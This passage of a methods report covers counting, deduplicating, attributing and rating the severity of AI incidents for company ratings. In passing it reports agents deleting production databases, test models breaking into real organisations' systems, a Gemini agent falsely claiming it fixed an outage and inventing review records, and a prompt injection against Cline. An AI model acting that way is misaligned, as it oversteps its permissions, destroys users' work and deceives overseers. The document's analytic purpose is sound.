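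3. **Cluster.** Gather records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries have a similarity of at least 0.2. The measure, TF-IDF cosine similarity, runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions, and gives more weight to rare words.
4. **Split.** Have a language model divide each cluster into incidents. It joins records of the same occurrence, of one continuous episode by the same system and company, or of a response to either, such as a lawsuit or recall. It keeps apart separate occurrences of the same kind, trend stories, pages about a system in general, and the same harm by different companies.
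5. **Check pairs.** Never merge two AIID or AIAAIC records in step 4, since human editors chose to separate them. Instead, have the model compare each pair of these with a similarity of at least 0.3, as well as groups from different clusters that may belong together. If it judges a pair to be the same incident, run it twice more without showing it the first answer, and go with the majority.
6. **Name.** Give the incident the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record or, if it has none, of its earliest record.

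This produced 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC account for 2,872, and the other 6,129 come from AIM alone. About two thirds of the list therefore depends on software both to identify incidents and to detect duplicates. The paper's methods section reports good agreement on labels such as risk type and provider, but those figures don't measure how often the merging went wrong.

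The Raine case shows how this procedure could miss a duplicate. The AIID's record is dated April, and AIM's two are dated August and November. These dates are more than 45 days apart, so step 3 would probably not join any of the three records. Step 1 could still join them if they share a link. That seems likely for the AIID record and AIM's August record, which lists more than thirty articles. The November record would join them only if it shared an article with one of them, and otherwise it could remain as a duplicate. A rater who borrows this procedure should add a search by the names of victims and court cases, with no time limit.

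### When it is unclear whether two records match

In step 4, the model keeps records separate when it is unsure. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. This makes sense for their study because a few duplicates would barely change a percentage based on thousands of incidents.

In a rating, a duplicate record penalises a company twice for one event. A lawsuit that stays in the news for a year will produce more records than a harm that one local newspaper covers once, so leaving possible duplicates unmerged probably penalises well-known companies the most. Merging every pair of records that might describe the same event would be no better, because a company with many similar failures would then appear to have had only a few.

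If two records have probability *p* of describing the same incident, keeping them separate overcounts by *p* incidents on average, and merging them undercounts by 1 − *p*. If the two errors are equally bad, the rater should merge the records when *p* is above one half. A rater who keeps records separate whenever there is doubt would merge them only at a much higher *p*.

Suppose company A has 40 records, 20 of which form ten separate doubtful pairs. The rater checks a sample of such pairs by hand and finds that 70% are duplicates. Company B has 34 records and no doubtful pairs.

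| Rule for doubtful pairs | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all apart | 40 | 34 |
| Merge all | 30 | 34 |
| Best estimate: 40 − (10 × 0.7) | 33 | 34 |

A looks clearly worse than B under the keep-apart rule, but the two are practically equal under the best estimate. A rater covering nine companies has far fewer pairs to check than a study of 9,001 incidents, so a person can read the doubtful ones, starting with the most serious. If some pairs remain doubtful, the rating should give the range, here 30 to 40, and should not rank two companies on a difference that depends on the merging rule.

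### How well software finds the matching incident

Software can at least find possible matches between reports and incidents. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could link a new report to the right AIID incident. They took 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the database, and left out "issues", where no harm had yet occurred. They trained several models on 75% of the data, used 12.5% for validation and tested on the remaining 12.5%, about 475 reports. Each model ranked all the incidents by how closely their text resembled the report's.

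The best model, a small one that compares embeddings, placed the right incident in its top three for 98.2% of the 475 reports and in its top ten for 99.0%. BM25, an older method that matches words, placed it in the top three for 58.4%. The best model's figure fell to 77.2% when it used only titles, so a rater should compare full descriptions and not just headlines.

A rater who wanted to merge records automatically would need to know how often the right incident came first. The paper doesn't give this figure, but two of its other results give a range. The mean reciprocal rank for the top three was 0.963, where a report scores 1 if the right incident comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. Together with the 98.2%, this means the right incident came first for between 94.4% and 95.4% of reports, so automatic merging would attach roughly one report in twenty to the wrong incident.

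Results in real use would probably be worse. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure whether the software can recognise a new incident, which is the decision that creates or prevents a duplicate. Incidents averaged nearly five reports each, so the model had probably also trained on other reports about many of the incidents in the test. The AIID also now has more than twice as many incidents, including more that resemble each other.

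Russo and colleagues also trained the model on increasing amounts of data, added in date order. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% with the smallest set and 95.3% with the largest, but fell to 88.3% in between. It makes sense for a rater to have software list the ten nearest incidents for each new record and have a person decide whether any match.

### Records that cover many harms

A single composite record can outweigh everything else in the count, which is a different problem from duplication. Mengesha and colleagues found twelve AIID records on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. They found two for 2024, which represented two harms, so the estimate rose at least 5,000-fold in a year.

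The increase comes from how they counted. Their software gives each record a range for the number of harms it represents, then adds up the ranges. Both records from 2024 were individual suicides, which count as one each. The three composites from 2025 were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The last two account for nearly the whole increase. Judging by the round parts of the totals, they contributed between 10,000 and 110,000 harms, while the other ten records contributed between 14 and 25.

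OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of these users got a harmful answer, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of harms. Mengesha and colleagues use it as a measure of exposure in a separate estimate. They treat the database total only as a lower bound and call such totals individually unrepresentative.

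The consequences would be worse in a company rating. Thousands of harms would count against OpenAI because it had published a figure, while none would count against Google, which had released no comparable data for Gemini as of May 2026.

Composites often originate in news stories. Paeth and colleagues describe stories that combine several incidents into a larger narrative and omit the details editors would need to separate them. Some harms are hard to divide into incidents however they are reported. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when it began or ended.

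A workable rule is to split a composite record only when its reports identify the separate events, for example by date, place or victim. The rater should then check each event against the existing list. For instance, AIID incident 711 covers a US regulator's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and some of those crashes may already have their own incident numbers. If the rater cannot separate the events, they should leave the record out of the count but keep it on file as background, and can still describe it in the text about the company.

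### One disclosure, three incidents

The AIID can also record one disclosure as several incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found that three models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reported all of this in one blog post, which the AIID recorded as three incidents.

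| AIID incident | Model | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1627 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web domain matched that of a fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In four runs it carried on after recognising that the target was probably real |
| 1628 | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company |
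| 1629 | An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real |

The three incidents almost certainly rest on the same reports. The AI Incident Database's page for report 7672 links it to all three. Each incident had 13 reports at that point, and the developer listing later showed 16 for each. All three are also dated 30 July 2026, the day of the disclosure. A rater who added up the reports for each incident would count 48, when there are probably only 16.

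Counting these as three incidents is defensible. The victims, models and methods were different, and because the cases involve different systems, they are not clearly variants by the AIID's definition. But they share a cause, since in each case the model was falsely told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The procedure of Allmendinger and colleagues doesn't give a clear answer. Read literally, step 1 would merge the three because they share an article, while step 5 would keep them separate unless a pairwise comparison found them to be the same.

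The choice affects the comparison with OpenAI. AIID records the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, although it involved several models. Incident 1633 covers both companies' agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. If 1633 counts once for each company, Anthropic has four incidents across these five records and OpenAI has two. If the rater also counts each underlying failure only once, both companies have two.

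For rating how companies behave, counting failures works better, with the number of victims and the damage recorded under severity. A study of how many organisations AI systems have harmed should count each harmed organisation. To allow either count, the rater can give every record an incident number and a separate number for the underlying failure, then use the same counting method for every company.

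## Assigning an incident to a company when the model sits inside another firm's product

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all of its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Three companies were involved. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere made Cursor, the coding tool that ran the model. PocketOS used the tool on its own systems, so it was both the deployer and the victim.

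A rater can easily count this as one incident, but the databases rarely hold enough information to decide how much of it to count against Anthropic.

### What the database fields leave out

When the AI Incident Database's editors can't identify a company, they enter a generic phrase, which can appear in any role. The database's *Software developers* page lists "Software developers" as the harmed party in a case where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted an engineer's production database, as the developer in a lawsuit over petrol prices, and as the deployer in a case where Claude Opus 5 reset a live database.

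Some entries in the AI Incident Database look like mistakes. On its *Unknown AI developers* page, two incidents list that entity as the deployer. Incident 780 gives the developer as a US soldier accused of generating sexual images of children, and incident 810 gives it as a group of pro-Nazi TikTok accounts. The editors probably swapped the developer and deployer in both. The page also includes incident 706, about scammers impersonating small businesses, which lists OpenAI as a second developer. The description doesn't mention any OpenAI product, so a rater should read the attached article before counting the incident against the company.

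The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists attackers as deployers in at least two cases. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that the AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. For the Binance theft, the AIID has six deployer entries, including "hackers", "cybercriminals" and "threat actors". None of the six is a company, and several must refer to the same people, so a rater can't use the number of names in a field as the number of organisations involved.

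Other records identify the product but not the model. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, a coding agent on Replit's platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, but the description doesn't identify the company whose model the agent used. An editor's note points to a similar case in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files, and there the product's name identifies the model developer. Companies that sell models under their own brand are easier to identify than companies that supply other firms, so counting incidents by named developer will probably make the companies with their own brand look worse.

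The largest gap is in misuse, where 45% of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data have no named provider or deployer. It is better to report these incidents as unassigned than to divide them among companies in proportion to the incidents that do name one. Dividing them would assume that both groups involve the same mix of models, which seems unlikely because some developers name themselves by publishing reports on the misuse of their own models.

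### Matching names to companies

A company can also appear under more than one name. In incident 1039, a support bot for Cursor, an Anysphere product, invented a login policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. The AIID lists both Cursor and Anysphere as deployers, and both Anysphere and "Unknown LLM developer" as developers. A rater who added up the deployers would count Anysphere twice.

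The AIID's editors sort out names by hand. *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, 2025) proposed automating part of this work. It was a project by three business students at George Washington University, and the AIID published it on its blog. The students turned each name into an embedding and sorted the names into 100 groups with k-means clustering, which puts each item in the group with the nearest centre. They then labelled the groups by hand and drew a graph that linked developers to deployers, and both to the people allegedly harmed.

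The graph may help someone explore the database, but a rater needs names grouped by company, and embeddings group them by similar meaning. "Cursor" and "Anysphere" belong to the same company but have little in common as words, and two rival AI laboratories could easily end up in the same cluster. The post gives no error rate, and Muzaffar and colleagues write that the method needs better tuning for incident reports.

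A rater covering nine companies can make a table of names by hand. Each row needs the name as it appears in the database, the company responsible for it, and the dates when that company was responsible. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly code a brand under the organisation responsible for it, such as Instagram under Meta, and link a brand or subsidiary to a company only if the company owned it at the time.

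Several of the lawsuits on Google DeepMind's incident sheet involve Character.AI, a chatbot service whose owner, Character Technologies, is in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General has asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A sale could give the same chatbots a new provider, so the dates of incidents matter, and deaths that occurred before a sale should stay on Character Technologies' record.

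The rater also has to decide how much of a corporate group to rate. Allmendinger and colleagues include, under Alphabet, changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind, which is only one part of Alphabet. A rater could include or exclude Google Search, but should treat Meta's news feed and Alibaba's shopping sites the same way.

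### Rules for identifying each role

Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook has the most complete public rules for assigning these incidents to companies. Coders work from the articles and ignore the databases' role fields. The codebook takes its definitions of deployer and provider from the EU AI Act. The upstream provider is the company that supplied the "implicated component", the part that failed or through which the harm occurred.

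Several of the finer rules are worth copying:

- A platform whose own chatbot answers users in public is the deployer of that chatbot.
- Someone running a scam for money is a deployer, unlike a private user.
- A researcher testing a system already on the market is its deployer. In a company's own test before release, the company is.
- If a company leaks what users gave it or trains on it, the company is the deployer of that processing.
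- A company that an article names but does not show acting in the incident gets no role.

To find the upstream provider, the coder briefly describes the component that failed before looking for its supplier. This order keeps the coder from assigning the incident to a well-known model just because the headline names it. If a hospital's note-taking software leaks records through an unsecured database, the component is the database, and the language model's supplier has no role. If the software writes a wrong dose into a patient's notes, the component is probably the model. If no passage in the source supports a label, the coder enters "unknown".

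Two Anthropic models applied these rules. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a fixed 10% sample. Allmendinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Across three runs, kappa was 0.86–0.92 for providers and 0.66–0.84 for deployers. Agreement was probably lower for deployers because an article may not make clear who was in charge of the product's use, whereas the product usually carries its provider's name.

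These figures show that the rules are clear enough to apply fairly consistently, but two models from the same company could also agree because they make the same mistakes. A human coder checked 100 incidents and agreed with Opus at a kappa of 0.92 across all labels combined. The paper gives no separate figure for upstream providers, the role that matters most for a company selling models to other firms. A rater who uses this method should have a person check a sample of upstream labels and perhaps use a coding model from a company outside the rating.

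### Why the upstream results say little about OpenAI or Anthropic

Allmendinger and colleagues' main analysis leaves out upstream providers. Adding them as a check raised the number of incidents by only 53, from 1,901 to 1,954. Alphabet accounted for 11 of the added incidents, Meta for 10, Amazon for 7 and NVIDIA for 6.

The 53 incidents exclude any upstream incident attributable only to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show that models inside other firms' products cause few incidents. The analysis covered only companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), using filings up to the end of September 2026, and excluded OpenAI and Anthropic as private companies. Both supply models to many other firms. OpenAI had more incidents as a provider or deployer than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranked high.

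The number is low for other reasons too. Including an upstream supplier added an incident only if the incident wasn't already in the sample through another company. Another 23 upstream links dropped out because the supplier's filings were uncoded or it had no annual filing from before the incident. The coders could also identify a supplier only if an article named it. The check was adequate for testing whether including upstream providers changed Allmendinger and colleagues' results on disclosure, which was its purpose.

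The published dataset has a field for upstream providers, so a rater should be able to count the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic directly, though that count would be a minimum.

When they break down results by company, they assign each incident to its deployers, and to its providers only if they can identify no deployer. If several companies share the role, each gets an equal part. This avoids counting any incident twice, but it would undercount a model developer's incidents. If a bank's customer-service bot gives harmful advice, they assign the whole incident to the bank and none of it to the laboratory whose model wrote the advice. If a private user gets the same advice from the laboratory's own chatbot, there is no deployer, so they assign the whole incident to the laboratory. A company that sells mostly to businesses would therefore look safer than one that sells mostly to the public,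 even if their models behaved identically.

### Four ways to count a shared incident

A rater could count an incident in full against every company involved. This rule is easy to apply, and no developer can lower its count by selling through intermediaries. But it ignores what went wrong. In August 2023, Snapchat's My AI chatbot posted an unintelligible image to users' feeds, and Snap blamed a software glitch. Snap had built My AI on OpenAI's technology, so the rule would count the incident in full against OpenAI, even though the fault may have been in Snap's code.

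An equal split makes the shares add up to one incident, but each share depends on how many names the record contains. The petrol lawsuit (1559) alleges that California fuel retailers used Kalibrate's pricing software to reduce competition. The AIID lists ten retailers by name, so Kalibrate's share is 1/11. Merging Speedway with its owner, 7-Eleven, and Sam's Club with its owner, Walmart, raises Kalibrate's share to 1/9, although its conduct is the same.

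Splitting by role avoids that problem. The rater fixes a weight for each role in advance, such as 50% for the model developer, 30% for the product provider and 20% for the deployer, and companies in the same role share its weight. But no data support these weights or any others, and the weights stay the same whether the error came from the model or the customer.

Finally, a rater could count an incident against the model developer only where the model's behaviour contributed. To test this, the rater can imagine the same product with a model that behaved as its developer says it should. If the harm would probably have been avoided or reduced, the rater counts the incident as one, and otherwise as zero. If there isn't enough evidence to tell, the rater marks it "unclear".

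According to the OECD's summary of the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the data by mistake after misinterpreting a routine task. If that is right, the model's behaviour contributed to the incident.

| Rule | Anthropic | Anysphere | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Split by role (50/30/20) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only where the model's behaviour contributed | 1 | Not scored | Not scored |

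If the rating covers only Anthropic, the other two companies' shares simply drop out. The rater shouldn't add them to Anthropic's.

The rule for assigning incidents can change which developer looks worse. Suppose developer A has 10 incidents, all involving private users of its own chatbot. Developer B has 4 incidents of that kind and 12 in other firms' products, each with a separate provider and deployer. The model's behaviour contributed to 9 of A's incidents, all 4 from B's own chatbot and 3 of the other 12. B looks worse, by 16 to 10, if every incident involving a developer's model counts, but A looks worse, by 9 to 7, if the model's behaviour must have contributed.

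| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | 10 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Equal split | 10 | 4 + (12 × 1/3) = 8 |
| Split by role (50/30/20) | 10 | 4 + (12 × 0.5) = 10 |
| Only where the model's behaviour contributed | 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

B looks much worse under a full count, slightly better under an equal split, and the same under the role weights. The deployer-first rule from Allmendinger and colleagues would give A 10 and B 4.

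The contribution rule fits best for rating model developers. A customer's carelessness may affect who should pay damages, but it doesn't make the model's mistake any smaller, so there is little reason to divide the count. An equal split would suit other purposes, such as measuring each company's share of all recorded incidents.

The contribution rule misses failures by the developer that don't involve the model, such as a leaked database of chats or poor monitoring of abusive accounts. The rater should count these separately, applying the same test to whatever else the company supplied. The rule also needs evidence that is often missing. In the example, suppose the rater could rule out a contribution from the model in only 4 of B's 9 remaining incidents, leaving 5 unclear. B's count would then be anywhere from 7 to 12, and the rater couldn't say whether A or B did worse. The rating should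 show that range, with the full count next to it as an upper limit.

### Character.AI and Google

The lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots show that assigning an incident to a company can depend on a disputed supply relationship. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the court had to take as true at that stage.

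According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to form the company. The complaint suggests that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023, Google also supplied cloud computing for the service. In August 2024, it rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal that gave it a licence for the startup's model.

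Google told the court that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in the startup and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting. Its spokesperson also told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

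The court let the main claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, explains that Google could be sued as a component-part maker because the complaint alleged that the app was designed and developed on Google's architecture. The court also found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective, because its employees had raised concerns about LaMDA. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that the court couldn't yet consider whether Google or Character Technologies had dealt with those concerns, and that such evidence could have changed the result later.

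A court is now unlikely to rule on the facts, because the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

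On the undisputed facts, Character Technologies was both model developer and product provider, and the users were private individuals, so there was no deployer. A full count would give Google one incident for each lawsuit, and an equal split would give it half an incident. Role weights would give it nothing unless the rater accepts that Google built part of the model. Under the contribution rule, the rater would mark Google's part "unclear".

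The remaining links are weaker evidence. Cloud computing did not produce the messages Setzer received. The licence came about five months after his death and let Google use Character Technologies' model, so it doesn't show that Google supplied anything to the startup. A rater could fairly list the cases under Google as allegations about an upstream role that Google disputes, but shouldn't count them the same way as the lawsuit over Google's own Gemini chatbot.

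### Claude in Palantir's Maven system

Anthropic's entry on the Future of Life Institute's incident sheet includes press reports that Claude may have played a role in a US strike on a school in Iran. The US military reportedly used Claude through Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. If so, Anthropic would be the model developer, Palantir the product provider and the military the deployer. Anthropic would be assigned one incident under a full count, a third of an incident under an equal split, and half an incident under the role weights given earlier.

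All three figures depend on Claude having been involved in this strike, which is unconfirmed. Even if the military was using Claude in Maven at the time, analysts may not have used it for this target. If they did, a rater would also need to know what they asked, what information the system gave the model, whether its answer was wrong and whether anyone checked it. Misreading good information would be a failure of the model, but if Claude correctly summarised an outdated target list, the fault would lie mainly with whoever maintained the list.

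A rater should therefore mark Claude's contribution as "unclear" and describe the case in words. Much of the evidence is probably classified, so the label may have to stay for years. A rater can separately use Anthropic's contracts and policies to assess whether the company should have supplied a model for military targeting at all, without settling what happened at the school.

### A Gemini agent with someone else's instructions

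The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673* concerns a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 in May 2026. A software developer had combined the agent with a third-party "autonomy rule pack", a set of instructions for working by itself. The developer asked it to repair some authentication checks. According to *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines* (Bondarev, 2026), this should have required changing about 70 lines in three files.

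The agent instead deleted nearly 30,000 lines. it-daily's *Manipulated npm package triggers unsafe agent behavior* describes how the agent then pointed the website's traffic to a correctly written address that didn't exist, which took the site down for 33 minutes. After the developer restored the site by hand, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem itself and produced false records of a consultation and a review. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, and according to the AIID, Google had not independently verified it.

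Bondarev's headline gives Gemini as the cause, while it-daily's gives a manipulated software package. The AIID's fields don't resolve this. They list Google DeepMind and two generic groups as developers, and two more generic groups as deployers. They include the rule pack among the systems involved but omit its maker from the companies. Splitting the incident equally among the five developer and deployer entries would assign Google a fifth of it. Splitting it equally among the parties that really had a role (Google, the maker of the rule pack and the software developer) would assign Google a third.

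The contribution rule is easier to apply to each of the agent's actions separately. If the rule pack included an instruction to make broad changes without asking, that may explain much of the deletion. It is less likely to explain why the agent claimed to have restored a site that a person had restored, since working independently doesn't require false claims. The cause of the false records is less clear. If the pack required a record of a consultation before each step, the agent may have invented one to comply, in which case both the pack and the model contributed. Reading the rule pack could settle much of this, so a rater should try to get a copy. Until then, the best entry is one alleged incident for Google, with the model's contribution marked as likely for the false recovery claim and unclear for the outage.

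### Open-weight models

These questions are even harder for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have released models this way. Once someone runs a copy on their own computers, the developer can't see the conversations, close an account or withdraw the model. It may never learn that its model was involved in a harm.

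A rater may not know which model was involved in an incident. Incident 784 covers a dark web manual that encouraged criminals to blackmail children by using "nudifying" tools on their pictures. The AIID lists the toolmakers only as "Unknown AI developers" and "Deepfake creators". Such a tool could easily run on an open-weight image model, but the record doesn't identify one. A company that hosts a model can detect similar misuse and publish a report about it, which then becomes an incident under the company's name. A low count for an open-weight developer is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same count for a company that monitors its users.

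If a record identifies an open-weight model, the rater should find out whether anyone had modified it. If the original model produced the harmful output, the contribution rule applies. If someone had retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the developer's part was to release a model that others could change in this way. That may be a serious failing, but the Future of Life Institute's index has a separate indicator for it, and a rater with a similar indicator should avoid penalising the developer twice.

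An incident should still count against a developer that didn't know about it, because the developer gave up its ability to monitor use when it published the weights. Its lack of knowledge does affect how a rater judges its response. The rater can't fault a company for failing to ban a user it couldn't see, but can still ask what the company tested before release and whether it fixed the weakness in its next model.

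### Evidence to look for

The following evidence is the most useful for deciding whether a model contributed.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Where it may turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Which developer was involved, and whether the problem affects a model still in use | Product settings, the victim's write-up, court exhibits |
| API contract, the agreement under which a firm connects its product to the model | Which uses the developer allowed, who had to monitor them and who could cut off access | Public usage policies, court filings; the contract itself is usually confidential |
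| System prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model | Whether the model disobeyed its instructions or followed bad ones | Published code, rule files, the provider's account of the failure |
| Permissions and safeguards | Who could have prevented the harm, and how | Logs and technical reviews from each company |

The model's name should come from a source that could have known it, such as a product provider's statement or a log. A screenshot in which a chatbot names its own model is weaker evidence, because models sometimes get this wrong. The date of the incident also matters, because many products change their default model without notice or let users switch between models.

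Often, more than one company could have prevented the same harm. In February 2026, someone attacked Cline, a coding tool that used Claude to sort problem reports on the software site GitHub (incident 1680). The attacker reportedly hid instructions in text that the model read, exploited a weakness in the automated workflow and obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. A publication token that still worked then allowed the release of an unauthorised version. The attack might have failed if the model had ignored the hidden instructions, if the workflow had had fewer permissions or if Cline had already cancelled the token. Under the contribution rule, Anthropic gets one count if the model acted on the hidden instructions, and Cline's own mistakes don't reduce it.

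This research takes time, and a rater will be tempted to spend most of it on the best-known companies. That would skew the results, because more searching resolves more of the "unclear" incidents. The rater can avoid this by setting the same search limit for every incident of similar severity, such as two hours for a death and twenty minutes for a minor outage. If the search ends without an answer, the rater should leave the incident as "unclear" and note which evidence is missing.

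## Rating severity consistently

In a simple count, the death of Adam Raine and the 33-minute website outage in the Gemini case are one incident each. Severity ratings should distinguish them, but the same death falls at different levels on different scales, many records have no rating, and people using the same scale often rate the same incident differently.

### Four ways to rate one death

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out three OECD levels for harm that has occurred: incident, serious incident and disaster. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The paper also defines a serious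 hazard, which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster. Apart from death, the criteria mostly repeat the word "serious" without giving a threshold, and Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may set its own.

The machine-written severity tag in the OECD's AIM doesn't reliably follow these levels. The Raine record is tagged "AI incident", although a death that ChatGPT contributed to would be a serious incident under the OECD's definition. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), about another 16-year-old, has no severity tag. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe AIM's severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values such as hazard, injury and death. They want AIM to adopt a reporting form whose severity options run from hazard to disaster.

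The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an optional severity scale from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its *CSETv0* page defines five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. "Severe" includes events in which a small number of people died or were gravely injured, or almost were.

The MIT tracker rates each type of harm separately from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT recently expanded the list from ten types to 13 by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published anchors (descriptions of what belongs at each level) for a closely related ten-type scale that it used in an expert survey. For physical harm, injuries without loss of life are at most level 2, 1 to 99 casualties are level 3, and more than a million deaths are level 5.

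The table shows where two events fall on each scale. The first is a user's death, assuming the AI system contributed to it. In the second, a robot would have killed a worker if a colleague hadn't cut the power.

| Scale | User's death | Worker nearly killed | Records with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Serious incident (second of three levels) | Serious hazard | Not a database |
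| AIM's tag | "AI incident" or blank | Hazard, if tagged | Unknown; 3 of 7 in a small sample |
| CSETv0 in the AIID | Severe (fourth of five) | Severe | About 100 |
| MIT, physical harm | Substantial (third of five) | Negligible | About 1,600 |

A rater can't convert one scale into another. An incident that CSET's annotators called "severe" could be a 1 for physical harm on MIT's scale if someone nearly died, a 2 if someone was gravely injured, or a 3 if someone died. An MIT level 3 could likewise be "severe" on CSET's scale if one person died, but would probably be "critical" if 99 did.

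Even within MIT's scale, a 3 for one type of harm doesn't equal a 3 for another. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the tool, doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent across types. Under the published anchors, the $6.34 billion theft from Binance would be level 4 for financial loss and Raine's death would be level 3 for physical harm, so a rater who compared the two numbers would rank the theft above the death.

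### How many records have a rating

The CSETv0 ratings cover about 100 incidents, in a database whose incident numbering has passed 1,800. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found more generally that editors and annotators fill in the AIID's optional fields inconsistently. The database lists eight CSETv0 incidents in which people died but only six rated "severe", and the totals leave room for at most one "critical", so at least one fatal incident must have a lower rating or "unclear". This happened even though two annotators classified each incident independently and others reviewed their work.

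The AIM sample in the table covers the two teenagers' deaths and sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. All three tags are "AI incident". Seven records are too few to estimate a share for the whole monitor, but enough to show that the tag can't be used to rank harms.

MIT has by far the best coverage. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the June 2026 export, which had 1,498 incidents, each with 30 severity columns covering direct, indirect and inferred harm for ten types of harm. Many of these ratings carry little information, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. MIT noted that only one incident in an earlier version of the tracker scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

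### The MIT pilot

In a pilot published in June 2026, MIT tested how well people agree when using its severity scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID's reports on ten incidents, including at least one from each of seven risk domains. Each reviewer rated the severity of ten types of harm for every incident, for a total of 100 ratings per reviewer. They worked separately, followed the same instructions as the language models, and used no outside information. Their agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, compared with 0.56 when they sorted the same incidents into the EU AI Act's risk tiers.

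Quadratic weighted kappa compares the reviewers' actual disagreements with those that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired ratings / average squared difference if the ratings were paired at random)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means agreement worse than chance.

| Reviewer | Incident 1 | Incident 2 | Incident 3 | Incident 4 |
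|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

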